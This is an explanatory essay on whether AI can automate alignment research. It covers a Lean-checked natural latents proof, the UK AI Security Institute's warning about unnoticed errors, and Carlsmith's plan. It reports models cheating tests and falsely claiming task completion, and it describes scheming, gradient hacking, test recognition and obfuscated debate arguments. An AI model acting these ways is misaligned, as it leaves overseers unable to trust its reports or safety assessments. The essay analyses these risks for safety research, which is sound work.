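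Having two people formalise an idea separately, and then proving that one version carries over to the other, gives much better evidence than asking AI models to review the proof. One person had a team of OpenAI and Anthropic models look for cheating in the AI-assisted proof, and they reported none. Another commenter pointed out that reading AI-written text might put a model in the same state as the model that wrote it, so it might go along with any cheating. Two people working separately could also make the same mistake, but this is less likely, and Lean can check the proof that carries one version over to the other.

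The follow-up work showed that the danger was real. One contributor, relying mainly on GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof that extends the theorem to any number of observables. The contributor had looked over the formal statements and was happy with them, but a question from another reader led them to notice that the proof, though valid, covered the wrong kind of redundancy. It dealt with latents that you can still recover when any one observable is left out, whereas the contributor had meant latents that you can recover from any single observable. The two kinds are equivalent for two observables but not for three or more. The contributor later added proofs for the intended kind and for everything in between.

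Claude Opus 5 found a smaller mismatch in the proof with the constant of 698. Claude rebuilt the proof from scratch and confirmed that it had no missing steps and used only Lean's standard axioms, but the main theorem in the shared files still used 1771. The better constant was in a separate result that nobody had yet connected to the main theorem.

### How much the theorem matters

The gain in speed is hard to dispute, though nobody can quantify it. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on a proof that was wrong, and Gillen and Harwood worked part-time for several more months without finding a proof. Lorell and the models found one in about a month. Lorell could draw on what people had learned in the meantime, including which approaches fail and strong numerical evidence that the conjecture was true. The models were also newer than those available in 2025, when one participant gave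 Google's Gemini a plausible approach and it didn't produce a proof.

People disagree about how much this speeds up alignment theory. In 2025 the authors called the theorem a bottleneck for their work, and in 2026 Lorell still described it as very useful-looking. But one person who later improved the result said they had used many tokens on it, though little of their own time, and had not thought it particularly important for the wider theory of natural abstractions. They mostly found it a fun challenge. When proofs take little of their time, researchers can more easily pursue a side question in the background while thinking about something else. This can also draw attention to a problem just because it has a number that people can lower. In the same discussion, someone opened a prediction market on how low the constant would be by the end of September.

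If the authors are right about the theorem's importance, it lets them use deterministic latents throughout and removes the caveat that weakened their earlier paper. It also removes one reason to abandon the Kullback–Leibler measure, since the result they feared they had lost is true. The theorem shows only that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one nearby. It doesn't show that useful natural latents exist in the systems people care about, or that a human and an AI system would agree on how to divide the world into observables, which the guarantee of translation assumes. Lorell's models had a precise inequality to prove because people had spent years deciding that mediation and redundancy were the properties to require.

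## Wentworth and Lorell: keeping the theory in human hands

Lorell let language models write a proof and had not read it closely. But Wentworth and Lorell don't plan to hand over the work that came before the proof, such as deciding which properties of a latent matter. They report that models have helped little with this work, and they argue that better models would still leave people with the hardest part, which is judging what the models produce.

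### What they delegate

In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was using AI for theoretical alignment work. Wentworth answered that when he and Lorell are working, Lorell tries to pass something to a language model at least once a day on average. He said the models did best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They could occasionally combine a few such facts to complete a conceptually simple but technically dense proof, and they could very often write useful code. For anything novel, he said, they were almost always useless, stringing together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

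Somebody later asked in the same thread whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any different. The question dates from June 2026 at the earliest, because Every's *The Moral of Fable* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5 as a new release that month. One reply, apparently Wentworth's, says that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had begun to speed up their programming dramatically even before Fable. It wrote simple empirical tests well and mostly tested what they had asked for, but it had mediocre taste, and they would not trust it to write their research code unsupervised. For other work, the reply says, the models were still mostly a better search engine. Another reply, apparently Lorell's, says that both new models were definite upgrades at things earlier ones already did fairly well, but that it was too early to tell whether they were better at novel theory. The person who asked had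 noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

Abram Demski had described a similar split two years earlier in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). Demski reported that a model might write junk code, but that the code would eventually work if you kept pointing out the problems. Conversations about technical safety research produced only "garbage". Demski could run the code and tell the model what had failed, but no error message would show that an idea about agency was bad.

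Wentworth and Lorell made one attempt a day, so their verdict rests on a lot of experience, but it's still the impression of two people working on one theory. They didn't give different models the same tasks or record how often each succeeded, so nobody can tell how much the result depends on the models, the problems or the way they asked. Lorell's later Lean proof suggests that the way they asked mattered, since it took a month of trying different approaches on one problem rather than handing over a question during the working day. The proof doesn't clearly contradict the March report, though, because the models had a precise statement to prove and nobody knows whether the proof contains a new idea.

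### The plan

Wentworth describes the pair's plan for alignment around the end of each year. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, gives the latest version, which has three steps:

1. Understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability work reliably. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model.
2. Look through an AI system's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal.
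3. Direct the system's own planning ability at that concept, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

The two researchers concentrate on abstraction because they think it would also block many other plans. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a model that appears whenever the model is honest. The pattern might represent honesty, or something that happened to accompany honesty in the tests, such as short answers. With a theory of abstraction, researchers would ideally know which concepts to expect inside a model and how to recognise them.

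They hope to test such a theory on ordinary physical systems. In a box of gas, every collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their motion. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an initial error of one part in 10²⁰ would grow as large as the quantity being predicted after twenty collisions. Soon the only useful facts left are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. That is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the same few concepts. A second approach would study minds instead of physics, by training neural networks of several designs on real-world data and looking for similarities in how the networks represent it.

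Natural latents came out of the work on physical systems, and Wentworth calls them a major foothold, but they leave a lot unexplained. For example, they may show which quantities belong in a law about gases without showing what the law is. They also constrain what information a good summary contains much more than how it represents that information. Wentworth and Lorell now mainly aim to find the next foothold, and they don't yet know what it will look like.

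If very capable AI arrives soon, Wentworth and Lorell expect to have to outsource some of this work to it. They think progress would still depend mostly on how well people understand the subject, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop", work that looks plausible but is worthless. So they plan to stay focused on foundations until very late.

### The ignorant client

This argument goes back to Wentworth's 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, which begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A less scrupulous expert could have drawn something that satisfied the client. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment to be in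 the client's position, however capable the AI is.

The essay gives a deliberately crude example. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed, and the model writes whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so they can trust its answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy with the results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler but to have the same cause.

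Mistakes like this are hard to fix by trial and error, because the people making them don't know that anything has gone wrong. Wentworth thinks better software could prevent some of them. In one story from the essay, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the flap lever, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore mainly advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to become more expert in it, especially in the parts that concern systems much smarter than people.

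Put together, the essay and the plan make roughly this argument:

1. To benefit from alignment theory that an AI produces, people must be able to tell sound work from work that only looks sound.
2. No mechanical test can do all of this for them.
3. They can do the rest only as well as they understand the subject.
4. Their understanding of how to align systems much smarter than themselves is poor.
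5. So human understanding will be the main limit on what outsourcing achieves, even if the AI is very capable.

### What machines and groups can check

Lorell's Lean proof shows how much mechanical tests can do. People accepted the theorem without understanding the proof, so not understanding it slowed them only in judging whether the statement was the right one and worth proving.

The plan also allows another kind of test. If a theory of abstraction makes predictions about gases or electronic circuits, AI agents could write simulations to check them. Wentworth and Lorell say Claude Code does simple empirical tests well. This would expose some bad theories quickly, but if a theory passed, someone would still need to judge whether its success with gases is evidence about the concepts inside an AI system.

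One person also doesn't have to do all the judging. In *Jonas Hallgren's Shortform*, Hallgren asks where in science a single human ever verifies that something is true, and compares science to Byzantine fault tolerance, methods that let a network of computers agree on a correct result even when some of them fail or send false information. The history of natural latents supports this, since other readers helped catch mistakes in both the 2025 proof and a later Lean proof. But a group helps much less if its members all misunderstand the problem in the same way.

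### Recognising a theory without being able to produce it

The essay opens with people who outsource work they could not do themselves. It would be too strong to conclude from this that only someone who can produce a theory can recognise a good one. Harwood and Gillen could tell that the 2025 proof was bad without being able to produce a good one, and Wentworth and Lorell, who knew the theory best, had missed the flaw.

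A reviewer of Wentworth's essay says that people who want to outsource alignment mostly rely on the principle that checking an idea is easier than having it, and that the essay doesn't properly engage with this. The reviewer argues that if the principle were mostly false, debate would be useless, and somebody who had solved alignment would be no more likely to convince others than somebody who hadn't.

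In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that the main difference between the two is that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth thinks this intuition comes from examples like passwords, which are easier to check than to guess, and equations, whose solutions are easier to check than to find. But these examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

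But a buyer who wants a program that stops doesn't need such a method, because they can reject anything complicated and ask for a program that obviously stops. People could treat alignment theories the same way and accept only those they can follow. This would reject some correct theories, and it would fail if every correct theory were hard to follow. It would also be risky if the AI were good at making bad theories look simple.

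Wentworth's practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that some understanding is necessary and more is better, which is much easier to defend. He says that even partial expertise makes a client more likely to notice errors. For example, a reader needs to know what entropy is to check Claude's counterexample to the stronger natural latents conjecture, but doesn't need the skill to have found it.

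### How much a better AI would help

Wentworth also claims that making the AI a better expert does little or nothing about the client's ignorance. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose an AI produces 100 theories, of which two are sound, and a reviewer accepts 80% of sound theories and 20% of unsound ones. On average, the share of accepted theories that are sound is

1.6 / (1.6 + 19.6) ≈ 8%

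If the reviewer learns enough to accept only 2% of the unsound theories, the share rises to

1.6 / (1.6 + 1.96) ≈ 45%

Now keep the original reviewer and improve the AI, so that 20 of its 100 theories are sound:

16 / (16 + 16) = 50%

The better AI helps as much as the better reviewer. Producing more theories of the same quality doesn't help, because the share of sound ones stays the same and the reviewer has more to read.

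Wentworth answers that non-experts can't reliably reward expert thinking about alignment, because they can't recognise it. Developers often improve a model by having people rate its work and training it to produce more of what they rated highly. Non-expert raters might train the AI to produce more convincing unsound theories, which would also make the reviewer's job harder. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI systems can become good at alignment theory through skills they learn elsewhere, such as in mathematics, where work can be checked much more reliably. If they can, the bottleneck Wentworth describes is less severe than it looks.

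AI could also help people get better at judging its research. The user who started the March thread hoped that AI systems would explain their theoretical advances well enough for skilled people to grasp the key insights. The essay's reviewer imagines an AI trained to give the most useful explanations it can, but sees two problems. People who don't understand alignment can't easily test whether the training works for alignment, and a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could still be somewhat useful to people who went one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal and had strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

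### What other theorists report

Some theorists had better results in 2026. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) say that AI tools can now develop and write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. They compare the change in their field, the theory of machine learning, to the one that AI coding tools brought to software engineering. Because a person supplies the sketch, the AI is doing work that Wentworth and Lorell also sometimes delegate, but Kearns and Roth describe the results more favourably.

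The clearest success in agent foundations outside natural latents comes from AIXI Labs, a research group that studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. *Announcing AIXI Labs* explains that the group doesn't insist on efficient algorithms, partly because today's AI systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook methods for learning from reward. Mikhail Mironov, a visiting fellow there, worked on a safety proposal called Golden Handcuffs, in which an agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. The proposal is meant to guarantee that the agent will not cause any event with a simple enough description, such as dropping an anvil on its own head, unless the mentor would have caused it first.

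The promise depends on how to measure an event's simplicity. For ordinary strings, the classical coding theorem links simplicity to probability. If a randomly chosen program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing some string, then a program of 10 bits, give or take a fixed constant, can produce it. In *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines*, Mironov (2026) reports that a similar link fails for a kind of machine that decides when to stop. Cole Wyeth posed the problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved the main theorem. GPT-6 Astra supplied most of the proofs in the appendix and drafted the text with Claude Fable 5. Mironov then edited and rewrote the text.

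This goes well beyond what a better search engine could do. Still, a person chose a precise question, and people proposed the safety scheme that made it interesting. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), written under the mentorship of the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, also credits AI with substantial help on its mathematics. It studies how people can work against their own future selves, and defines new kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard test of whether a player could gain by changing a single move. The credit doesn't show that the idea of treating self-sabotage as a game came from a model.

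People discussing mathematics make a similar distinction. In a thread that Mo Putera started, users discussed a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro. Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem, considered the proof elegant enough for "The Book", an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. One commenter pointed out that mathematicians also have to invent definitions and new concepts.

These favourable reports also have weaknesses. Theorists are more likely to write up a problem that a model solved than one it failed on, whereas Wentworth and Lorell described their failures. Nobody has published a test in which several theorists give the same models the same mix of precise and imprecise problems.

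### Doubts about the theory itself

Critics also question whether Wentworth and Lorell's own work is making progress. A reader of *The Plan* objected that they try to jump from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, which makes the theory too simple and "probably basically useless". The reader thought natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and the general concept of a tree, and recommended first studying many individual words in detail. The reader also admitted they had not followed the work closely since summer 2024.

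Another commenter thought the pair had understood some very simple cases a little better but wrongly believed they were close to a definitive theory of concepts. The commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The commenter also guessed that about 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to our understanding of concepts, and later said the number might be closer to 1,000. The first reader strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth third among all philosophers of alignment.

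Participants also disagree about whether an AI's planning ability can be retargeted. The commenter who made the comparison with economies thinks that values are spread so messily across a mind that no small edit could replace them. Another participant replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, and that these plans aren't much worse than those they make for themselves, so planning may be fairly separate from goals. The commenter then imagined a clever person alone for 50 years on an island with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small change to that person's brain could make them spend much of the time on one hard problem in number theory. The commenter argued that the person would keep wondering why they were working on it, and that removing this habit might ruin their ability to solve the problem, since solving it requires asking open-ended questions. After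 several hours of thought, the commenter became a little more optimistic but still found the idea unpromising.

All these people know the subject well, yet they disagree about whether natural latents, a theory written by humans, are progress. They would probably have at least as much trouble judging a rival theory from an AI. This supports Wentworth's view that judging theories is a serious bottleneck, but it also casts doubt on acquiring more expertise as a remedy.

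## The UK AI Security Institute's warning about errors nobody notices

Wentworth's ignorant client accepts bad theories because they can't tell them from good ones. In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that something similar could happen to developers whose agents mostly run experiments. They warn that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

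### A chain of safety assessments

The argument is about a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment research, and confirm that these agents aren't *scheming*, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people align and test a slightly more capable generation, which helps with the next. People hand over more of the research with each generation, until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

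Before using each new generation of agents, somebody has to decide whether it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for this decision an *overall safety assessment*, which uses all the available research to estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that among many agents given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should actually be scheming.

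Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the possibility that the plan appears to succeed but the assessment contains serious errors that nobody notices. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation, though in that case people would know they had failed.

The Institute expects unnoticed errors to come from *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A larger panel of reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but if reviewers all lean towards the same mistake, it only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and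 Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could recover from a long shared mistake, but developers who are too optimistic about an AI system may discover theirs only after the system is in use.

Two hard-to-supervise tasks matter most to the argument: judging whether a measurement reflects alignment, and combining evidence that shares assumptions.

### Does the measurement reflect alignment?

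Since developers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, they have to judge how much their substitute tests tell them.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved*. The company's best overall measure is automated auditing, the kind of test that Chen and colleagues ran with Petri. Scores improved greatly during 2025, but a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs of such recognition. They examined the models' internals to estimate how much it mattered. They also removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and the finished model recognised tests less and behaved better. Leike's best guess is that test recognition has a minor effect compared with the overall progress.

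This reading of the evidence is reasonable and rests on a lot of careful experiments. But it is still a guess about what the scores mean, and Leike calls the audits "very imperfect". Another researcher could accept all the scores and be much less reassured about a future model with real power.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all depend on the persona selection model of AI behaviour, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters an AI has learned to imitate from human writing. If the theory doesn't hold for the successor, all ten papers could be misleading.

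Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose researchers start at even odds that the new agent is misaligned, and each of ten studies halves those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

which is a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after the results are in, there is a 20% chance that one shared assumption is false and the studies are worthless. In that case the researchers are back at even odds, so the overall probability of misalignment is

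0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

The risk is about a hundred times higher than in the independent calculation, even though every study may have been carried out perfectly. Ten more studies with the same assumption would leave the risk at 10%. If researchers could instead reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall to about 1.1%.

Real assessments would be harder because researchers wouldn't have a list of the assumptions that papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training (*gradient hacking*), every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail together. People could limit the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose those papers, they would have to trust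 its choice.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions, so the case against relying on agents depends on how they compare with people. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human errors.

Bowkis and colleagues have measurements showing that AI systems produce bad work and misreport it. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Neither figure shows that reviewers would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their five reasons are mostly about why they may become harder to catch.

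One reason is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes ten calculation mistakes and ten unjustified assumptions, and reviewers catch nine of the mistakes but only one of the assumptions. Training that removes everything they caught leaves one calculation mistake and nine assumptions. The agent would seem to have improved greatly, because reviewers with the same catch rates would now find about two errors instead of ten, but they would still miss about eight, compared with ten before.

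The paper does not measure this effect in research. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, gave an analogy in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A program that learns the board game Go only by playing a weak opponent will learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then lose badly to a strong one. An agent that learns from flawed reviewers might similarly become good at satisfying them and bad at research.

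Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers miss because a person would be unlikely to make them. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name and realise it was being tested. Other leaks can be much less obvious. Experiments have found that models can recognise their own writing, so they might spot a model-written test through clues no human reviewer would check. How often this would spoil a safety test without anyone noticing is a guess.

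The volume of AI research could make shared assumptions harder to find. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share an assumption, while a thousand form 499,500. Bowkis and colleagues support their worry about hurried reviewers with a 2012 review of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on computer advice. The bias is well documented in other fields, but the review can't show how strongly it would affect alignment researchers.

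Some future safety arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all, though this is only a prediction. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it if Lean had checked it, but no program can check an argument that an AI system is safe in the real world.

The remaining reason, that AI systems share more of their errors than human researchers do, has the most evidence.

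### How often models are wrong together

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses. The judges were five small models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

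10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

So even when all ten agreed, their agreement was worth only about as much as that of three or four independent judges.

Leading models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make several accurate models look wrong at once.

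Using models from different developers is an obvious remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to try it, having found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one provider and those from several. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that mixing model families makes errors less correlated without doing much to prevent joint mistakes. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

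p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model accepts 25% of false claims (p = 25%). Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, roughly what mixing families achieved in one set of their tests, lowers the share of false claims that both models accept from 13% to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that accept only 20% of false claims lowers it to under 10%. When the tests measured this share directly, mixing families lowered it from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal judgements and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

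Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth. Consistency checks therefore can't catch the errors Bowkis and colleagues fear most, where everything is consistent but wrong.

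These experiments show that AI systems share many errors, at least on short questions with known answers. They didn't compare the models with human experts or test them on whole research projects. The claim that errors would be more correlated in automated alignment research than in human research is therefore still a prediction, though a plausible one.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably grade a task, they can't train agents to do it well just by rewarding the answers they like. One proposed remedy is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, if they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check its predictions. To predict well, the agent might have to learn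 what makes models honest or dishonest.

However, the agent learns about honesty only as existing tests measure it, so it may miss forms of dishonesty that the tests miss. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over, because doing so would require grading the harder task. Bowkis and colleagues aren't reassured by models' success at fuzzy tasks such as writing, because people can recognise good writing fairly reliably and developers could therefore train models on it directly.

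Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers trained it to avoid racism when it answered factual questions, but after they taught it poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do, but thinks AI companies rely on it too heavily.

Irving nevertheless expects models to become good at many fuzzy tasks within a few years, as companies gather more data and train models on their own criticism. This is consistent with the paper's warning, because an agent could be excellent at most fuzzy work and still make the mistakes that its training data contains and its reviewers also make.

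To trust generalisation, researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over to hard tasks or a better way to grade those tasks. The other proposed remedy is meant to improve the grading.

### Dividing the judgement into parts

*Scalable oversight* is a family of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a human judge may need to settle only the one point on which the argument depends.

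Bowkis and colleagues find two gaps. First, some of the parts still need difficult judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Dividing the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody yet knows how far this holds for alignment research. Second, combining the answers can introduce errors. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, whose conclusions are true if every step is sound. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and as the ten studies show, people can judge every part correctly and still get a total that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

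Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, found a further difficulty by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but couldn't fix one called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to the error. Irving says there is still no good solution. Experiments on current models can't show how debate would work between much more capable ones, because current models' debates break down after a few turns.

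Leike reports that Anthropic devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and doesn't really know why. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and on finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen. Researchers could then measure whether an oversight method improves people's judgement. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely, which would leave fewer correlations to find.

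### Human faults and measurable failures

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also follow fashions, share assumptions and approve of work that merely looks good. If an assessment written entirely by people would be just as unreliable, their argument is mainly a reason not to build the next system yet, and only secondarily a reason to be careful with agents. Whether agents make assessments less reliable depends on the comparisons above, and nobody has measured the two kinds of research side by side.

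Automation also makes some checks easier. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, which would expose careless mistakes and results due to chance. Replication would not reduce the 10% risk in the ten-study example, because each repeat would rely on the same assumption as the original.

A better reply is that many alignment failures require little fuzzy judgement, because people already know what they look like and can score them. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten such failures, and the improvements held up on hidden tests. Leike adds that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence directly, and that they can still read and understand what such a researcher does. People reviewing the important results can also notice a recurring error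 and instruct the agents to avoid it. Carlsmith, whose more hopeful plan starts by automating empirical research, points to humanity's fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science.

These replies are convincing for the early stages, when people still choose the measures and write the safety assessment, but weaker for the later stages, when agents would increasingly do both. If an agent invents a flawed measure, every later study that optimises for it inherits the flaw. Even now, someone has to judge how much safer a system is because it does well on ten known failures.

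### Conceptual judgement inside experiments

*Automation collapse*, an earlier post from the same institute, explains why developers can't avoid this kind of judgement by running more experiments. Suppose an AI invents a new training method, and people accept it because the resulting models pass their tests. They still need an argument that an unsafe model would have failed those tests, and they must either write it themselves or check one that an AI has written. The post concludes that an AI-invented method checked only by experiment needs as much scrutiny as one people invented.

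A commenter on Leike's post points out that a model also makes dozens of small, fuzzy choices when it writes research code, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting. People can't double-check them all, and because the choices are part of everyday work, people can't confine the problem to a separate list of fuzzy tasks. Most of the choices probably matter little, but it is hard to know in advance which ones matter.

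Leike says that Anthropic's alignment researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on research taste. That may be true, but time is a poor measure of how much those decisions matter. In the ten-study example, the experiments might take a year and the discussion of their shared assumption an afternoon, yet almost all the remaining risk depends on whether the assumption holds. If agents ran the experiments in a week, the safety assessment would be ready nearly a year sooner but would be no more reliable.

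After leaving the institute, Irving co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that is betting partly on theory. It thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because models do best on work that can be checked, and proofs can be checked. This reverses the usual expectation that AI will speed up empirical work more than conceptual work. The bet still depends on human judgement about whether real systems behave like the mathematical model of superintelligence, because a proof about the model is useful only if they do.

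## Carlsmith's plan: automate empirical work first

Joe Carlsmith agrees that people are poor judges of conceptual work, but he still sees a role for AI in it. In April 2025 he proposed first automating the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. Once AI systems do that research well, developers could use those systems' cheap labour to learn when to trust AI on the rest.

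### Leike's minimal system

The plan builds on an idea Jan Leike proposed in March 2022, while he was at OpenAI. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he suggested that people could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research and help align its successors. They may then not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once.

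Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and wondered how good the best of a million ideas from a future model might be. Later that year, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposed using AI to produce most research so that people could concentrate on evaluating it.

A reader of the first post objected that a system optimised to impress reviewers also learns to fool them. Selection alone can cause this problem. If one idea in 10,000 is excellent and one in 1,000 is worthless but looks just as good, a million ideas will contain 100 excellent ones and 1,000 worthless ones that look excellent. A reviewer who picks from the best-looking ideas will then pick a worthless one ten times out of eleven. Another participant pointed out that reviewers can reject good ideas, since the system can produce more, as long as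 they don't accept bad ones. That participant doubted that people could meet this standard, but wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems.

Carlsmith's target is an AI system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet that description. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it with such a system's help, and they might succeed with that help where they would have failed alone. But this depends on the system being safe, since one whose work is subtly wrong could leave people worse off than if they had no help.

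*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds plans similar to Carlsmith's at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but questions whether companies will spend their resources on them once they have human-level AI.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People evaluate "number go up" research by checking whether a measurement improved. Capabilities researchers do a lot of this research, and alignment researchers do some, for example when they try to make a model sycophantic less often.

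In normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its result and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith credits experiments and mathematics for this, and notes that progress is harder in fields with less of either, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. He counts most empirical alignment research as normal science and thinks it has unusual advantages. Alignment researchers can read and change every number inside a model and run the experiment again, whereas neuroscientists have very limited access to a living brain.

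Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people can check its results only by thinking and arguing, regardless of how much insight the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, because nobody could test it properly at the time. Researchers can now run debates between models, so a similar proposal today would be empirical.

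### Judging the work and judging its source

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. They could read it and check the physics, which Carlsmith calls *output-focused evaluation*. Or they could find out who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it, which is *process-focused evaluation*.

Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only because an ordinary person would struggle to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. By contrast, anyone can check that 3,233 is 53 times 61 by multiplying, so it doesn't matter who made the claim. The source matters almost as little for a Lean proof, but much more for a philosophical argument.

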